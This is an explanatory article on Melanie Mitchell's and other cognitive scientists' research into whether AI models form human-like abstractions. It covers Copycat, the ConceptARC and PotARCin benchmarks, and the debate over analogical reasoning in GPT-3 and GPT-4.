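# Melanie Mitchell and other cognitive scientists on whether AI models form human-like abstractions

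## What Mitchell means by abstraction, and how ConceptARC tests it

An abstraction is a general concept or rule that a person or machine draws from particular cases and can apply to new ones. People form abstractions constantly, and from few examples. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI models do the same or reach many of their correct answers by narrower methods that would fail in unfamiliar situations. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, has worked on abstraction in people and machines since the 1980s. In 2023 her group published ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that test whether a solver can use simple concepts such as "inside" or "same" across many different situations. Much of the disagreement is about what researchers can infer about a solver from a high score on such a test.

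### Analogy as the engine of abstraction

Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, explains abstraction through the concept "bridge". A computer vision system can label a photo of the Golden Gate as a bridge. People also understand the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song and a bridge loan, and they can even say what lies on each side of a bridge across the gender gap. These look almost nothing alike, but in each one something joins two sides across a gap. Making an analogy means seeing that two different situations share the same structure of relations, and in Mitchell's account analogy drives abstraction. A person who maps the essence of a river bridge onto the gender gap extends the concept to cover both.

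She shares this view with Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), Mitchell was teaching high-school mathematics in New York when she read the book and decided she "needed to be" in artificial intelligence. Hofstadter defines a concept as "a package of analogies". His research group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, treats analogy-making as the core of cognition, something a brain does many times per second.

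Most people would give analogy a much smaller role, since they tend to associate it with school tests and figures of speech. Hofstadter and Mitchell reason that nobody meets exactly the same situation twice. To recognise a protest march, or to tell a friend "the same thing happened to me", a person has to match a new case to old ones that differ from it in nearly every detail. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, people made sense of it by calling it a tsunami, a fire or a war. If ordinary recognition works this way, a machine that cannot make analogies will struggle whenever a situation departs from its training data, and Mitchell held in 2021 that AI systems were brittle at least partly for this reason. One can object that Hofstadter and Mitchell stretch the word "analogy" until it covers most of thinking, but her tests rely on a more modest premise, that someone who has a concept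 can use it in situations that look different from one another.

### Copycat and conceptual slippage

Hofstadter and Mitchell studied the process on a small scale with Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles. The project began in 1983 and continued into the 1990s. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Nearly everyone answers ijl, using the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet".

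Now put ssrrqqpp in place of ijk. The literal rule gives ssrrqqpq, a rigid and unappealing answer, because the string so plainly consists of four pairs. The pairs also run backwards through the alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, describe two ways of adapting the rule and call both reasonable:

- Read the string from left to right as before, and let "successor" become "predecessor". The last pair changes from pp to oo, which gives ssrrqqoo.
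- Keep "successor", but read the string from right to left, so that "rightmost" becomes "leftmost". The opening pair changes from ss to tt, which gives ttrrqqpp.

In both answers "letter" has also become "group of letters". Each of these replacements is a conceptual slippage, in which a related concept replaces the original one under pressure from the context. In their later chapter *The Copycat Project* (1995), Hofstadter and Mitchell compare this pressure to the strain that precedes an earthquake, without which nothing slips. There is no reason to read ijk backwards. A person who did so anyway, and also swapped successor for predecessor, would get hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call "downright bizarre". A good solver changes only the concepts that the situation gives some reason to change.

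Copycat stores its knowledge in a network of roughly 60 concepts. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can slip into the other. Small pieces of code, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call codelets, run in a partly random order. They propose groups within a string and correspondences between strings, and incompatible proposals compete. The network changes as the codelets run. Once one pair of opposites has slipped, the links between other opposites shorten, which makes a second slippage of the same kind more likely. A variable called temperature tracks how much coherent structure the program has built. When there is little, the temperature is high and the program's choices are more random. The temperature falls as the program builds a consistent interpretation.

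Temperature also helps when the program gets stuck. *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) uses the target xyz, where the obvious rule fails because z has no successor. More randomness lets the program break up its structures and try another interpretation. It can then match the a at the start of the alphabet with the z at the end, reverse everything else, and answer wyz. On ssrrqqpp, the 1988 version often produced either of the two reasonable answers. In the printed run, it did not answer ttrrqqpp, which Hofstadter and Mitchell put down to "an unlucky throw of the dice".

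This design also reflected a disagreement with the psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose structure-mapping theory holds that people make analogies by aligning the relations in one situation with those in another. Before the program that implements her theory can align two situations, a person or another program has to write each one out as logical statements. Mitchell objects that this leaves out much of the work of making an analogy. Whether pp counts as two letters or as one pair depends on what the solver is comparing it with, so description and comparison have to happen together. Mitchell also acknowledges that Copycat's makers built its concept network by hand and that the program never learned a new concept.

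### Performance and competence

Copycat's makers could inspect every concept in their program. With a neural network, which learns from data and stores what it learns as numbers, researchers mostly have to infer abilities from test scores. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a subject visibly does, such as its score on a test, from competence, which is the general ability the test's designers want to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that a subject can perform well without the competence, or have the competence and perform poorly, so inferring ability from scores is risky.

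RAVEN, a puzzle collection from 2019, is a clear example. Its puzzles imitate a well-known intelligence test in which the solver picks, from eight candidates, the figure that completes a three-by-three pattern. The software that generated RAVEN made each wrong candidate by changing a single attribute of the right one. A solver can therefore find the answer by choosing the candidate with the most common shape, size and shading. Mitchell recounts that another group trained a network on the eight candidates alone, and it reached about 90% accuracy. College students, who did see the pattern, averaged about 84%.

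Mitchell's remedy is to test one concept in many forms. Odouard and Mitchell tried this in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) with two networks that scored each candidate answer separately and so could not use the majority vote. The networks reached 73% and 89% on standard RAVEN puzzles, but only 49% and 62% on 210 new puzzles that varied the concept of sameness and that the designers judged easy for people. The standard score was not a good guide to the networks' grasp of the concept, even with that shortcut closed.

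### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to resist such shortcuts. He published it in 2019, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Chollet made its 1,000 puzzles by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to four, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule behind the pairs and apply it to a new grid, called the test input. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

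In one of Chollet's puzzles, the input grids contain coloured stripes, and the hidden rule is roughly "select the colour of the topmost stripe". A solver compares the example pairs of input and output grids and looks for what they have in common. The colours change from pair to pair, so the answer can't be a fixed colour, but the chosen stripe is always at the top. The solver then gives the colour of the top stripe in the test grid.

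People do this by looking at pictures, but language models usually receive text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. In the coding that Mitchell's group used, the row [2 1 0 1] stands for red, blue, black, blue. A model might receive a miniature striped grid as the rows [2 2 2], [0 0 0] and [1 1 1], and the correct colour would be 2. The digits are only labels, so the rule the designer had in mind doesn't depend on 2 being larger than 1, although a model that works from numbers could make use of that fact.

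ARC is based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, which *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) restates as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. In ARC, the example pairs are the experience and the transformation rule is the skill. By this standard, even expert play is weak evidence of intelligence if it took millions of practice games to acquire.

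A fair comparison of people and machines also requires some control over what each already knows. Chollet therefore limited the puzzles to core knowledge, the basic notions that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others think are innate or learned very early. He assumed that a solver knows about objects and how they persist and touch, small numbers and comparisons such as "largest", and simple geometry, including lines, symmetry and containment. He left out language and other learned symbols. Spelke's list also includes agents with goals, but solvers don't need to know about these for ARC.

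Machines did badly on these puzzles for some years. In a 2020 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, the best program solved 21% of 100 hidden puzzles with three guesses at each. By 2026, according to Beger and colleagues, reasoning models scored close to the maximum on the original corpus.

### One concept, thirty tests

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) kept the format of Chollet's ARC but objected that many of its puzzles are hard even for people, so a machine could make real progress on basic concepts while its score barely changed. They also objected that ARC lacks systematic variations on a concept. Without these, someone who sees a program solve one puzzle about counting cannot tell whether it can count in general or solved that puzzle some other way.

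The difference can be large. The program that came second in the 2020 contest solved the striped puzzle. Odouard and Mitchell then wrote 14 variations on "top" and "bottom". One required the solver to extract the topmost object, and another to move an object below a stripe. The program solved four of the 14 (29%). It had also solved a puzzle about moving objects to a boundary, but it solved only one of 12 variations on "boundary" (8%). Odouard and Mitchell offered these results as an illustration of the method rather than a measurement.

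ConceptARC applies the method on a larger scale. It covers 16 concepts, including "above and below", "center", "copy", "count", "inside and outside" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has 10 puzzles with three test inputs each, which makes 30 tests per concept and 480 in all. Later papers often count every test input as a separate task. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote the puzzles by hand because they doubted that any program could generate interesting variations on a concept without already understanding it.

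Three puzzles test sameness at different levels of abstraction. In the most concrete, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver keeps only the lines that have the same orientation, so "same" refers to direction rather than shape. In the most abstract, a grey line divides the grid into two halves. The solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they differ. Here sameness is a relation between two whole arrangements, and the solver uses it to decide what to copy. A shortcut that only matches shapes would solve the first puzzle but fail the third.

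A solver that scores high on a varied group of puzzles has probably grasped the concept, because it is unlikely to have found a separate shortcut for every puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues concede that a few puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, and that a few others can be solved by copying the test input.

### The 2023 results

The researchers gave the puzzles to people online, to the two leading programs from the 2020 contest and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. Every solver had three attempts at each test input and received credit if any was correct. People solved 91% of the test inputs, the contest winner 52% and GPT-4 25%.

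Human accuracy was also consistent across concepts, above 90% on 11 and above 80% on the other five. The machines' scores varied far more. On "extend to boundary" the winning program scored 77% and GPT-4 7%, while on "copy" both scored 23%. The winning program had 142 hand-written grid operations and searched for a sequence of them that reproduced the example pairs. Its author did not feel that it brought anyone "closer to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, yet it solved 52% of ConceptARC.

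In the sample of wrong answers that Moskvichev and colleagues examined, many human errors were careless slips or near misses. One person copied an object to the correct place and then deleted the original, which suggests that they understood copying even though the answer was marked wrong. The researchers found the machines' errors harder to interpret. However, they also excluded 67 of the 482 people they recruited, most of them for empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers. This was a sensible precaution, because failing on purpose was the quickest way to finish the study, but it probably raised the human average.

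GPT-4 was itself handicapped by a very brief prompt and by having to work from digits while people saw pictures. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev addressed both problems in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). They wrote a prompt with detailed instructions and a solved example, and told GPT-4 when an answer was wrong so that it could try again, up to three times. For the pictures they used GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. To save money, they ran it only on 48 "minimal" puzzles, the simplest the designers could devise for each concept.

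| Solver | All 480 test inputs | 48 minimal puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 95% |
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, brief prompt | 25% | – |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 33% | 65–69% |
| GPT-4V, images | – | 23–25% |

The better prompt helped, and with GPT-4's randomness set to zero, the gain was larger than the table suggests. The model solved 33% of the tasks, up from 19% with the brief prompt, but this was still far below human accuracy. GPT-4V did much worse when given the tasks as pictures, though its low score could reflect poor vision as easily as a missing concept. It could not reliably turn a picture of a grid into colours and numbers, so the researchers asked it to describe its answer in words. They marked the answer wrong whenever the description was wrong, even if the model had stated the correct rule. The text results are therefore stronger evidence for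 Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 could not robustly form abstractions about basic concepts in contexts outside its training data.

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, have since far exceeded GPT-4's scores. Beger and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% with a single attempt at each test input, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt.

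## Mitchell's case that correct answers overstate abstraction

Mitchell does not think that o3's score on ConceptARC can show whether the model used the same concepts as people. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, she recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists can't assume that their subjects think like human adults. Her advice comes down to six principles:

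- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
- Vary the test items to find out whether the ability holds up.
- Be curious about how the subject arrives at its answers.
- Keep performance and competence apart.
- Study failures closely, and publish negative results.

The horse Clever Hans shows why control experiments matter. In Germany in 1904, Hans seemed to be able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Some observers suspected a hoax, but Hans also answered correctly when his trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer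 or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans was using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Testing Hans on more sums under the original conditions would not have revealed this, because he would have answered them correctly.

A test can also underestimate its subject. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget argued that babies under about nine months do not know that a hidden toy still exists, since they don't search for it. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. When Mitchell's group examined what lay behind o3's score, they found both overestimates and underestimates.

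### Asking the models for their rules

Beger and colleagues reported that score in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, which first appeared in October 2025. They were responding to a result from late 2024, when an early version of o3 scored 76% on a set of ARC puzzles, and 88% with far more computing. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether such models solve the puzzles using the concepts the designers intended.

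Mitchell and her colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC tests to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each test, the model had to return an answer grid and a plain-language rule describing the transformation. The researchers presented the grids as digits in some runs and as images in others, with or without the option to write and run Python code. For comparison, they used answers from the 2023 experiment, in which people saw pictures and described their solution after getting a grid right.

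The team then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule captures the designer's concept, an unintended rule fits all the example pairs but uses a different pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit all the pairs. The sorting takes some judgement. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed on about 85%.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
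|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

The human figure is lower than the 91% from 2023 because it counts only the first of the three attempts. Extra attempts help people about as much on Chollet's original ARC. In the 2024 study *H-ARC*, participants solved 59.9% of the public training set on the first attempt and 76.2% within three. Formatting also affects the models' scores. Claude's score would have been 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Small differences in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of who understands the concepts better.

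### Right grids from the wrong rules

The rules differed much more than the scores. When o3 had Python available and produced a correct grid from text, about 27% of its rules were unintended or incorrect, compared with about 7% for people. Without Python, o3's share was about 32%. The table below covers only correct grids, and its models had Python available.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
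|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules (last column) because some participants wrote nothing useful. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules to 9%. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, given that 91% of the classifiable human rules were the intended ones, but it makes the size of the gap between humans and o3 uncertain.

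One puzzle shows several objects arranged vertically, and the solver has to remove the top and bottom ones. A participant described the rule in almost those words. Working from text, o3 proposed removing any object that touches the highest or lowest non-empty row, and the researchers counted that rule as intended too. Gemini sorted the shapes by size and by the number that coded for their colour. The designer's rule depends on neither, and a person looking at the picture never sees the colour codes. Gemini's grid was wrong, so this mistake would have shown up in an ordinary accuracy score.

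Accuracy scores don show when a rule of this kind happens to work. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density (the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them). Shapes under others tend to have cells missing, so this works on the example pairs and on the puzzle's test inputs. It would fail if, say, a hollow shape lay on top. In another puzzle, o3 used the largest colour number to decide which cells to overwrite with which colour. By coincidence, the colour out of place had the higher number in both examples.

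The wording of the rules supports the same conclusion. People wrote about shapes, lines and squares more often than the models did, while the models wrote more often about cells, rows, columns and pixels. Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they chose the word lists after reading the rules.

These findings depend on the stated rule reflecting how the model found its answer. The researchers found that the rule described the accompanying grid in 92% to 98% of the text answers, depending on the model, but a model could still produce a grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it. The rules also vary from run to run. In a check on 48 tests, each model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs only about 55% of the time, although the overall proportions were stable. The results therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its method on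 any particular puzzle.

### Whether an unintended rule is a failure

An unintended rule fits every example the solver was shown, so it is not wrong in the ordinary sense. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026), warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They are concerned about whether an unintended rule will carry over to new cases and whether people can understand it.

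The study's figures allow a rough check on the first point. With text and Python, o3 gave about 137 unintended rules, of which about 76 (55%) came with a correct grid, compared with about 264 of 275 intended rules (96%). Gemini's numbers are nearly the same. The 96% is expected, because an intended rule by definition gives the right grid if the solver applies it properly. But the unintended rules had also fitted all the examples, and they led to a wrong answer on the next grid nearly half the time. Some of those puzzles may have been harder. Even so, this is better evidence against the shortcuts than the fact that people would not have used them.

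The comparison with people has another weakness, because people saw coloured grids while the models read digits. People might also look for patterns in the numbers if they were given digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers have treated high scores with the same digit coding as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that they are challenging that inference. The reply is enough to defend that challenge, but it doesn't settle how much of the difference between people and models comes from the input.

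In *What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick studied language models that did poorly on a range of reasoning tasks. Adjusting only the small subset of a model's parameters that encodes the input could bring its performance close to perfect, although the improvement did not always carry over to other datasets.

Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether models depend on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. They conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the usual coding, meaning that training on ARC puzzles has tied its skill too closely to those digits.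 Grids of punctuation may also just be harder for a language model to read, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without digits, so most of its ability did not depend on them.

### Images and the opposite error

When the puzzles were shown as images, the models produced the intended rule more often than the correct grid. With Python available, o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of the tests and the correct grid on 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. On the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, o3 gave the intended rule from the image but then produced the wrong grid.

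The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found visual errors like these in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues read through models' reasoning on ARC-style puzzles and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception (*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, 2026). o3's score of 5.6% on images is therefore not good evidence that it lacks the concepts, because, like Piaget's babies, it may have more competence than the test reveals.

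### One rule, five uses

Beger and colleagues did not repeat the rule study with newer models. In September 2026, three of them (Beger, Yi and Mitchell) published *PotARCin*, which tests more recent models by a different method. It checks whether a model can use the same rule in several ways, instead of asking the model to state its rule.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) uses the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a model answers the key questions about a concept correctly without understanding it. The term comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have put up to impress Catherine the Great. A short exam works for people because anyone who misunderstands a concept will probably get at least one question wrong. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can pass the exam and still fail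 at closely related tasks. For example, a model might define a concept correctly and then fail to recognise an instance of it.

PotARCin applies this idea to grid puzzles. Take the striped puzzle in Chollet's corpus, where the rule is to select the colour of the topmost stripe. Someone who has grasped the rule should be able to do five further things:

- Definition: write a program that gives the right output for any grid of this kind.
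- Classification: look at five new pairs of grids and judge correctly, for all five, whether they follow the rule.
- Constrained generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a faulty pair, such as one that gives the colour of the wrong stripe.
- Inversion: start from an answer, such as red, and draw a striped grid that leads to it.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell ran five models twice on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, because AI companies have trained some models on the public ones.

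| Model | ARC-AGI-1, standard test | ARC-AGI-1, all five uses | P-ARC, standard test | P-ARC, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Gemini and Claude score about the same on the standard test but are 20 points apart on all five uses. Kimi comes last on the standard test but scores nearly twice as high as MiniMax on the five uses. The standard score evidently leaves out something about these models.

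The fall is harder to interpret, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A solver that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Every model passed all five more often than its separate scores would predict if the tests were independent. Kimi scored at least as high on each use on its own as on the standard test, but passed all five on only 39% of the puzzles.

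To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, the researchers retested 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. When they tested each use once more, at least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. Testing different uses exposed somewhat more failures, but most reflected unreliability that repetition would also have exposed. The difference nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when constrained generation is left out.

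PotARCin also has no human scores on the five uses. For P-ARC, the team checked that at least one colleague other than the puzzle's author could solve each puzzle in the standard way. The claim that a person who has the rule could use it in all five ways is therefore an expectation. It is reasonable for most of the uses, but many people could not write the program. Participants in *H-ARC* solved about 60% of the same 400 training puzzles at the first attempt on the standard test alone, so Gemini's 58% on all five uses is not obviously below what people would achieve.

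Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort to save money, which probably held their scores down. When the researchers removed Claude's allowance for intermediate reasoning, its score on all five uses dropped from 38% to 22%. The researchers judge the P-ARC puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1 as well as new, which also helps explain the very low P-ARC results. The models' standard scores fell sharply on those puzzles too.

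Beger, Yi and Mitchell emphasize contradictions. They looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer in another use of the same rule. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time on ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on P-ARC, so the models were usually contradicting a rule they had correctly written as code. But a correct program will disagree with most wrong answers, and these percentages don't measure how often wrong answers occur. By the paper's counts for ARC-AGI-1, models that had written a correct program later misjudged about 7% of the pairs they classified, and got about 16% of their invented pairs and 10% of their inversions wrong.

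Each use also ran in a fresh session, so the model could not see its own program when it gave the other answers. Some of the contradictions may just be variation between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles passed in both. Beger, Yi and Mitchell conclude that ARC-AGI-1 is not fully solved as a test of abstract skill. Their results support this to the extent that a solver who firmly grasps a rule should be able to use it every time, but the results do not show that people would meet that standard.

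## The dispute over whether language models reason by analogy

The most direct disagreement between Mitchell and other cognitive scientists centres on letter-string puzzles, the kind that Copycat solved. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy problem, and GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most of them. All three were psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Holyoak's experiments on analogy go back to 1980.

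### The case that GPT-3 could reason by analogy

Webb and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that had learned mostly by predicting the next word in text from the web. They gave it no practice on the tasks.

| Task | Example | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 ? | Odds of a correct answer 1.88 times as high (6.27 times with answers to choose from) |
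| Letter strings | If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? | Odds 1.76 times as high |
| Word analogies | Drive is to car as burn is to ? | At least as accurate on three of four problem sets |
| Stories | Which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third? | Odds 0.37 times as high |

Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so multiplying them by 1.88 would take someone from 60% correct to about 74%. Most of the human participants were UCLA undergraduates. Participants' scores varied widely, and one person solved every digit matrix. People clearly outperformed GPT-3 on the stories, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in an initial test.

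Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that the ability arose from general training on text. They called it zero-shot because GPT-3 solved the problems without training on the task. They had invented the digit matrices for the study, so these could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Problem types that were harder for people also tended to be harder for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7 for letter-string problems and 0.39 for digit matrices.

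Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a puzzle that Holyoak had once given to people. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do this would damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found it only after reading a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress along several roads. It failed on a children's problem about moving gumballs between two bowls, even though it could match the parts of that problem to those of a similar story. Webb and colleagues blamed this failure on its poor grasp of the physical world, not on its ability to reason by analogy. They later defended GPT-4 in much the same way.

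GPT-3 had learned from far more text than any person reads, and they qualified their claim by calling its ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". But the main finding does not seem limited to one OpenAI model. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download.

### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected to the term "zero-shot". Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that letter-string puzzles appear on a number of web pages, so GPT-3 might have trained on them. Training data could also explain why GPT-3 and people found similar problems difficult, because solutions to hard problems may be scarcer on the web.

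Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet to make the puzzles less familiar. Their new order begins x y l k w b f z t n.

Suppose that b f z t changes to b f z n. What does p d i c change to? In the new alphabet, b, f, z, t and n are consecutive, so the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor. The letters p, d, i, c and s are also consecutive, so the answer is p d i s. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer p d i d, and one that just replaces the last letter with n would answer p d i n.

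Hodel and West made the puzzles even harder by widening some steps from one letter to two. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types. Its performance held up on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, which only require working with letters already in the string. Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too, but 121 students at the University of Washington solved them about as well as the originals.

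Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had recently introduced the term "counterfactual task" for a familiar task with one convention changed, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 = 13. They reasoned that a solver with a general procedure should do about as well under the new convention, while one with habits tied to the old convention should do worse. GPT-4 and the other models they tested beat chance on most of the changed tasks, but the results suggested that at least part of their skill did not transfer.

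### Symbols, moved blanks and reordered stories

Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam and Mitchell extended the method in a conference paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), and then in a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In the larger study, they reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. They tested 263 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting puzzles.

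On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Human accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols. People did much worse when the new string also differed in kind from the example, for instance by having pairs of letters instead of single ones. With one such difference, they solved 36% and GPT-4 solved 27%, and symbols now lowered people's accuracy too. The human robustness that Lewis and Mitchell found was therefore mostly limited to easy problems.

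They also checked whether the models could read the new alphabets at all. GPT-4 always correctly named the letter after a given one, even in alphabets whose letters had moved. In those alphabets, it correctly named the letter before a given one 97% of the time.

Lewis and Mitchell tested two variations of the digit matrices, and only one made GPT-4 much less accurate. The empty cell is always at the bottom right in the original problems. When it was placed at random, GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48% and GPT-3.5 did almost exactly the same, while people went from 72% to 77%. When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4 still solved 79% and people 70%. This second result favours Webb and colleagues, because a model that had only memorised number patterns should have struggled without numbers. The test was incomplete, however, because symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out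 the matrices that count up or down.

In one story problem, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the non-matching story, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides they are probably boring. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the matching story came first, but in only 13 (72%) when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

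The set had only eighteen stories, but Webb and colleagues' own data had shown the same pattern (16 correct against 11). Lewis and Mitchell also reworded the matching stories so that they no longer followed the original sentence by sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 was more affected by superficial features, but it was no less accurate than people overall.

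### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu agreed that GPT-4 does badly with a shuffled alphabet but disputed the reason. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, which requires counting, and that language models count poorly. In the worked problem, b f z t are letters 6 7 8 9, and they change to letters 6 7 8 10. The string p d i c is letters 21 22 23 24, so the answer must end with the 25th letter, s. A model that fails at the conversion will get the answer wrong even if it can reason by analogy.

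They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run computer code. GPT-4 solved 22% of the problems without code, but with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people. It used code without being told to, and only to look up the letters' positions. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, it again solved 22%. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but not enough to match people.

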